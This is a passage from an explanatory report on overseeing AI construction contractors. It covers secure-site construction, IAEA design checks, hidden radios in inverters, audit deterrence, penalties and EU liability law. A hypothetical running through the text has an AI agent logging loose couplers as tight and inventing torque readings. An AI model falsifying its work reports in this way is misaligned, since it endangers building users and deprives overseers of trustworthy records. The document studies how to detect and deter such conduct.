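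A courier then keeps the shipment in sight, or the container has devices that reveal tampering. If the courier loses sight of the shipment even briefly, any items in it that can't be inspected count as compromised. Under the State Department's *12 FAM 350 Construction Security, Construction Materials, and Transit Security* (1994), those items may still go into other parts of the building, but not the secure area. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, from the Society of American Military Engineers, notes that everything from bags of screws to whole air handlers has to go through the secure store.

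These rules assume that someone can vet the workforce. No agency issues security clearances to AI models, so an AI contractor's machines would have to count as uncleared workers. A trusted person would have to watch them and close up the walls.

### Checking a nuclear plant against its declared design

The International Atomic Energy Agency faces a related problem, because a country could add a pipe to a declared nuclear plant and use it to divert material. The country has to send the agency the plant's design. Until 1992, the design was usually due 180 days before nuclear material arrived, long after the concrete had set. The agency now asks for it as soon as a country decides to build.

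Inspectors then visit during construction and compare the plant with the declaration, a procedure the agency calls design information verification. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, they used laser scanners to record the pipework in rooms that people could not enter once the plant was running. The operator has to explain any pipe that isn't on the drawing, even if it doesn't look suspicious.

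Timing matters as much here as it did for the couplers. When Iran refused inspectors access to its reactor at Arak in 2008, the agency followed the work by satellite. Early in 2009 it reported that a roof now hid the inside of the reactor building. Iran let inspectors in that August.

The data hall's client can use the same method by scanning each area before the contractor covers it and comparing the scan with the approved model. Anything extra needs an explanation before the client releases the hold point. A scan shows only shapes, though, so a standard-looking battery cabinet with a radio inside would match the model.

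### Radios in solar equipment

In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that American officials had found unexplained communication devices inside some Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. The report relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained such devices. Utilities normally put a firewall between an inverter and the internet, but a hidden cellular radio would bypass it.

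The evidence for hidden devices in Chinese-made inverters was thin. pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) could not verify the Reuters report, which did not give the number of units officials had examined. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the report "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025).

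The US Federal Highway Administration gave the claim some official support in an August 2025 advisory, which warned of undocumented cellular radios in certain foreign-made inverters and battery systems used in roadside equipment. DW later found no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. The purpose of the radios remains unclear. A manufacturer that uses one circuit board in several products might fit a radio to all of them and mention it in only some of the manuals, but someone planting a radio for spying would want it to look like the same omission.

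For the data hall, the client could open a few battery modules and compare each board with the maker's parts list. If the hall has 24 modules and all of them contain a radio, opening one is enough. If somebody has altered only one module, opening one gives a 1 in 24 chance of finding it. A radio scanner can check all 24 in an afternoon, but it will miss a device that isn't transmitting at the time.

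### Which projects need this much control

Close supervision would have been expensive in Moscow too. To match the Soviet ratio of about three watchers for every ten workers, the Americans would have needed around 210 people to watch 700 labourers, 185 more than they had. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, the additional watchers would have cost $111 million over six years, which is more than the entire budget of the office building but less than half of the $240 million that Congress later provided to fix it. The Americans would also have had to watch the concrete factories or insist that the concrete be poured on site.

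So control is better than searching when an attack is likely and the secrets are valuable. Both were true in Moscow, where Soviet agents had bugged American diplomats for decades. For an ordinary building, searching is usually the better choice. Suppose full control would add $3 million to the price of the data hall, and a hidden device would cost the client $20 million. Even if the controls worked perfectly, the chance of a device would have to exceed 15% to justify them. If the chance were one in a thousand, the client should spend no more than $20,000 on controls.

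The American government also limits this effort. *ICS 705-1* requires surveillance technicians only at sites outside the United States where the builders lack clearance. The full set of measures makes sense for embassies, intelligence and military command buildings, and perhaps for a data centre whose contents a foreign state would try hard to steal.

Everyone else can concentrate on the few parts that compute or communicate. The data hall's client could buy the network switches and control computers itself, from stock, without telling the seller or the AI contractor which units it will pick. At handover it should remove the contractor's cameras and modems and replace every password and access key. It could then run the hall for a week with heaters in place of servers, the contractor's network connection unplugged, and a radio scanner on. If the cooling stops working, or something in a battery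 cabinet starts transmitting, the client has found a connection that isn't on the drawings.

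## Acting on discrepancies: payment, penalties and liability

Suppose an inspector tests five couplers before pour 18 of the data hall and finds that one turns at 90 newton metres. The AI contractor logged that coupler at 285, and the acceptance criterion is 270. Having a machine tighten it and going ahead with the pour would quickly fix that coupler, but it would also destroy the best evidence about the others.

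### When a check contradicts a report

A better response takes longer:

1. Secure the evidence. The inspector photographs the coupler before anyone touches it again, and checks the wrench on a calibration tester in case the wrench is wrong. The client copies the contractor's log before mentioning the problem, so that any later edit will show. The operator must keep the machine's raw readings, the model version and the instructions.
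2. Stop dependent work. The client withholds the release code for pour 18 and for any other pour with couplers from the same machine. Work on exposed cable trays can continue.
3. Widen the sample. The inspector tests every coupler in that section of steel, then some from other machines and other nights.
4. Open up. If the same machine tightened couplers that are already under concrete, someone has to cut into the slab. The client should start where a loose coupler would do the most harm, and add a few places drawn by lot.
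5. Find the cause. An agent's explanation is only a hypothesis, so the client should test it. If the agent blames a worn wrench, couplers that another wrench tightened should be sound. Running the same model with the same instructions on a practice cage can show whether the fault recurs.
6. Decide whether to demand a repair, reduce the price or reject the work.

US federal building contracts cover most of this with a standard clause from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), *52.246-12 Inspection of Construction* (1996). The clause splits the cost of opening up finished work as described earlier, and gives the contractor extra time for any delay if the work proves sound.

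The contractor must correct defective work free of charge. The government may instead accept it at a lower price, but only when that is in the public interest. If the contractor doesn't act promptly, the government may hire someone else to fix the work and charge the contractor, or terminate the contract.

A price reduction suits defects that cost money but don't endanger anyone. Suppose the cooling system draws 10 kilowatts more than the contract allows. At $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, that costs $10,512 a year, or about $263,000 over 25 years without discounting later years. The client might reasonably accept the system for that much less. But loose couplers at the foot of a column need repair, whatever price reduction the operator offers. The reduction should also be larger than the amount the contractor saved, so that the contractor doesn't profit from bad work.

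### How far the doubt spreads

One loose coupler says more about an AI contractor's other work than about a human crew's, because copies of one model share the same faults. An invented example shows how much more. In an ordinary group of couplers, 1% are bad by chance, while in a group with a shared fault, 30% are. The client initially thinks that 10% of the AI contractor's groups have a shared fault. If the first coupler tested in a group is bad, the chance that the group has a shared fault becomes

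(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 77%.

If only 1% of a human crew's groups had a shared fault, the same discovery would raise the chance to 23%.

The false log entry about couplers also casts doubt on other records the same agent may have made, such as the depth of the piles and the pressure in the cooling pipes. The client should list every item it accepted on the strength of that agent's record alone. Readings from the client's own wrench and cylinders that its inspector filled are still good evidence, and having more of them reduces the amount of work the client has to recheck.

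To limit the recheck, the client can start with the work that the likely cause would have affected, then have a sample of other work tested to see whether the problem extends further. Suppose the wrench on machine 3 lost its calibration, and the machine has tightened 180 couplers since the last good check. The inspector tests those that are still accessible, and the client has the buried ones opened up or treats them as suspect. The inspector then tests 60 couplers drawn at random from the rest of the work. If all 60 are sound, fewer than about 5% of the couplers in the rest of the work are probably bad, and the worn wrench remains a believable explanation. If several are loose, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, and the recheck should expand to everything built by the same model version under the same instructions. If nobody can find a cause, the recheck should cover all of that work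 from the start.

Some of that work may be on other sites. If the operator runs the same version on 12 projects, a fault at the data hall gives the other 11 clients reason to check their couplers. Otherwise, each might treat its first loose coupler as an isolated slip. The contract should require the operator to tell all its clients about a confirmed false record within, say, two working days, giving the model version, the instructions and the type of work.

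Operators will dislike these notices because each one exposes them to claims. As a compromise, an insurer could pass on the notices without naming the site. Another site may have different tools or drawings, so a notice justifies extra sampling there but not immediate demolition.

### Road audits in Indonesia

Checks can also prevent bad work if the builder expects them. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested this on 608 village road projects in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. Each village was about to use a government grant to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The average project cost about $8,900. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers, and could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived or for wages that nobody received.

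The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, 283 villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that they were certain to be audited. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, so the main threats were public embarrassment and having to return the money.

Olken measured the theft separately. After each road was finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random places and measured the thickness of each layer of material. Multiplying the thickness by the road's length and width gave the total quantities. Surveyors collected local prices from suppliers and recent buyers, and asked workers about their wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village had reported spending.

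Some sand and gravel is lost even when the builders are honest, so the research team built four 60-metre test roads from known quantities of material and measured how much it could still find afterwards. The villages did not hear about the engineering survey until the surveyors arrived.

In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road's main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting one. The estimated reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points in the main calculations, and the smallest estimate could be due to chance. Almost all the missing money came from inflated quantities, since the reported prices were close to the real ones.

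The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that had already received a first audit visit did not clearly differ from those still waiting for one.

Community meetings had a weaker effect. In a separate random draw, some villages received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the team accounted for its spending, and some of these also received anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but total missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points in either group, which could be due to chance.

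Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but did not reduce missing materials. Olken attributes this to workers having a personal reason to defend their pay, while nobody had as strong a reason to check the materials. Comment forms helped only when schools handed them out. Neighbourhood heads apparently favoured people who would praise the project.

These results are evidence that a guaranteed audit deters some theft, but about a fifth of the money was still missing where an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, mostly faults in procedure such as missing receipts, which seldom prove theft. Punishment also mattered, since the estimated share missing under a guaranteed audit was only 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. Some of the cheating may also have shifted to favouritism in hiring, because relatives of the project's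 head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on audited roads, and the auditors did not check who had the jobs.

The experiment also shows that detecting missing money depends on what an inspector measures. The auditors' ratings of the paperwork were related to how much money was missing, but their ratings of the physical road were not, even though those ratings broadly agreed with the engineers'. A road can look sound and still contain too little rock, so the engineers had to dig to find out. Some villages had covered their roads with asphalt and refused to let anyone break it, so Olken left them out.

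Each audit cost about $335, or $500 including the villagers' time and the economic cost of raising taxes. Olken estimated that the audits produced a net benefit of $245 per village, even after counting the officials' lost income as a cost.

### When cheating pays

A penalty deters a calculating contractor only if

p × F > g,

where p is the chance of detection, F is everything the contractor loses if the client catches it, and g is what it gains by cheating. Suppose the data hall's operator would save $10,000 in machine time by skipping the final tightening of the couplers.

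| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 95% | More than $10,526 |
| 50% | More than $20,000 |
| 20% | More than $50,000 |
| 4%, the old audit rate in Java | More than $250,000 |

If the contractor only has to do the skipped work, F is about $10,000, and the shortcut saves money on average at any detection rate below 100%. The contract therefore has to add charges, such as the cost of the wider inspection, the cost of the delay and a fixed amount for each false record. The FAR already lets the government charge the contractor for repeat tests after a rejection.

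The client can't rely on an enormous charge to make up for rare inspections, because courts in many countries may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the harm. A heavy charge also gives a contractor more reason to hide a defect it finds. The contract should therefore penalize an admitted defect much less than a concealed one. If the operator reports a loose coupler before the inspection, it should pay only for the repair.

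### Penalties for an agent with nothing to lose

A village head in Java could lose an election, but a fine for an AI agent's false report works only by getting the operator to change the agent or the checks around it.

The choice of model matters most. Suppose 100 couplers on a job fail, and agent A reports 70 of them as tight while agent B reports 15. The client finds half of the false reports and charges $2,000 for each. The operator would pay $70,000 in charges with agent A and $15,000 with agent B, so it should be willing to pay up to $55,000 more for agent B. Differences this large are realistic, since Advani found an even wider gap between models in customer service.

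The operator can also train its agent to report more accurately, but the reward has to depend on whether the report is true, not on passing the client's inspections. The operator should use its own practice cages with known defects and reward the agent for reporting a loose coupler as loose.

Both methods are slow. The operator may receive a charge months after the false report, when the model responsible is no longer in use. The client therefore also needs the right to suspend a model version from critical work immediately. If suspension leaves the operator's machines idle, it may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

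Deterrence also does little to prevent errors the operator doesn't know about. If the agent misreads the required concrete cover and the operator never notices, the operator hasn't decided to cheat. The prospect of a charge helps here only if it persuades the operator to look for such errors in advance.

### An operator that cannot pay

Some in the industry argue that holding operators liable under existing law is enough. Samsami reports in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* that the European Construction Industry Federation opposes new layers of liability where authorities enforce existing law, provided that human experts can document, audit and trace the use of AI. This argument is strong for a client with a contract, because the operator has promised a sound building and the client need not prove which part of the software failed.

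A licensed engineer may also be answerable. Samsami found that US civil engineering rules require the engineer in charge to control the work and be able to answer questions about decisions, but do not regulate the software. An engineer who signs 2,000 coupler records in an hour has not controlled the work. Samsami argues that human oversight needs a stated capacity that an auditor can check.

Relying on the operator is risky because it may not have the money. Suppose the data hall costs $10 million, and the operator is a small company with rented machines and $200,000 in the bank. If 20 pours need repairs at $150,000 each, the repairs cost $3 million, but the client can recover at most $200,000 from the operator.

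The operator's lack of money also weakens deterrence. For example, if the company can lose at most $200,000 and the chance of detection is 20%, its expected loss is at most $40,000. Its owners will find any shortcut that saves more than that worth the risk, unless they are personally liable or value the company's future. The client can reduce the problem by holding money back or finding someone else who will pay if the company can't.

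| Protection | For a $10 million data hall | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on verified milestones | $150,000 for each pour, payable after the client's own tests | Until the last payment | No help with defects found later |
| Retention: part of the price held back until the work has proved sound | 5%, or $500,000; half due at handover and half a year later | One year after handover | Smaller than the cost of a major repair |
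| Performance bond: a bank or insurer's promise to pay if the operator fails to perform | $1 million | Often until handover | The issuer may demand proof of a breach before paying |
| Latent defects insurance | Up to $10 million for structural defects | Often ten years | Exclusions; may not cover lost business |

How well milestone payments work depends on who verifies the milestone. The Indonesian villages received their money in three instalments, the second and third only after a village meeting approved the team's own account of its spending. On average, about a quarter of the money still went missing. For the data hall, the client could pay 70% of the price of each concrete pour once its inspector has checked the steel and watched the pour, and the other 30% when the independent laboratory reports the 28-day strength.

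Retention works best for modest defects. An operator will return to fix a $50,000 fault to collect a $500,000 retention, but it may give up the retention if the repair would cost $3 million. The client should keep the retention in a separate account, because otherwise an honest operator could lose it if the client went bankrupt.

A bank or insurer that issues a bond has a reason to examine the operator's finances before the job begins. If none will issue one, the client learns something useful about the operator. A client dealing with a small subsidiary can also ask the parent company for a guarantee.

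Insurance is the only item in the table that would still help if a defect appeared after five years and the operator no longer existed. Ordinary liability policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing and the cost of redoing bad work. With an AI contractor, one faulty model version could cause claims on 50 sites in the same year. An insurer may therefore limit the total it pays for claims with a single cause, so that each client recovers only a fraction of its loss. The client should find out whether the limit applies to its building alone or is shared across all the operator's projects, and whether the policy excludes losses caused by AI.

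### Claims after acceptance

Acceptance can end most of the client's rights, so signing the handover form too early can be expensive. Under FAR, inspections during the job do not count as acceptance. Once the government accepts the finished work, acceptance is final except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and rights under a warranty. According to the law firm Cohen Seglias, the government has to prove that one of the first three exceptions applies. If it does, the contractor must correct or replace the work.

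A latent defect is one that a reasonable inspection would not have found. The operator could argue that even a loose coupler inside a finished slab is not latent, because the client had a wrench, a hold point and the right to test that coupler before the pour. A court might then have to decide whether testing five couplers out of 60 was reasonable.

Fraud law is harder to apply to an AI contractor because fraud normally requires somebody who knew that a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Suppose the agent invented 40 torque readings and nobody at the operator knew. The client could still argue that the operator was reckless, for instance if the operator's own tests had shown that the agent reported 70% of loose couplers as tight. The False Claims Act, which applies to false claims for US government money, covers reckless disregard for the truth and does not require an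 intent to defraud. An ordinary fraud claim might be harder to pursue against an operator that never tested its agent than against one that tested it and ignored the results.

The exception for gross mistakes may fit better. American tribunals have generally applied it to errors so serious that no responsible contractor would make them, without requiring an intent to deceive. It is uncertain whether 40 invented readings out of 2,000 would qualify.

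A private client can avoid much of this argument by writing its own exception into the contract. The contract could state that acceptance does not cover any item with a materially false record, whether a person or a machine made the record and whether or not anyone knew it was false. The client would only have to prove that the record does not match the work, and its dated copies of the log would help. The operator may want a time limit, and ten years would be a reasonable compromise for the structure.

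### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes a manufacturer liable for certain harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Its definition of a product covers movable things, including those built into a building, as well as software and digital files that control machines. The data hall's couplers, its cooling software and the file that guides a drilling machine can therefore be products, but the hall itself is not. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so couplers already on the market before that date remain under the old rules, even if the contractor installs them next year.

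According to the recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, however they supply the software. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. So does an operator that develops an agent for its own use. The directive doesn't cover services as such, so a dispute may arise over whether a bad decision on site was a defect in the software or part of a building service.

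The directive offers the data hall's owner very little. Only natural persons can claim, and even they can't recover the cost of the defective product itself, damage to property used only for professional purposes, or purely financial losses. If a slab cracks because of bad couplers, the company that owns the hall can't use the directive to recover the cost of new concrete, ruined servers or lost business. It has to rely on its contract, its insurance and national building law, all of which the directive leaves in place.

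A technician injured by the same slab is in a better position, and no contract between the client and the operator can remove the technician's rights. If the operator is bankrupt, the technician may be able to claim against the developer of the AI or the maker of the couplers. The technician must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. A court will presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply with a court order to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the technician shows that a defect is likely. The defendant may rebut either presumption.

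These rights usually expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If the couplers fail and a slab collapses in year 12, a person hurt in the collapse may be too late to claim under the directive, even though the hall was designed to last 25 years.

The directive takes effect through national laws, and not every country will have its law ready in time. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late.

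The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act does little for a building client because, as Samsami found, its list of high-risk uses does not cover buildings, bridges or tunnels. In the United States, senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their main concern is cyberattacks, so their effort is unlikely to help a client ordering a data hall today recover the cost of defective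 concrete.
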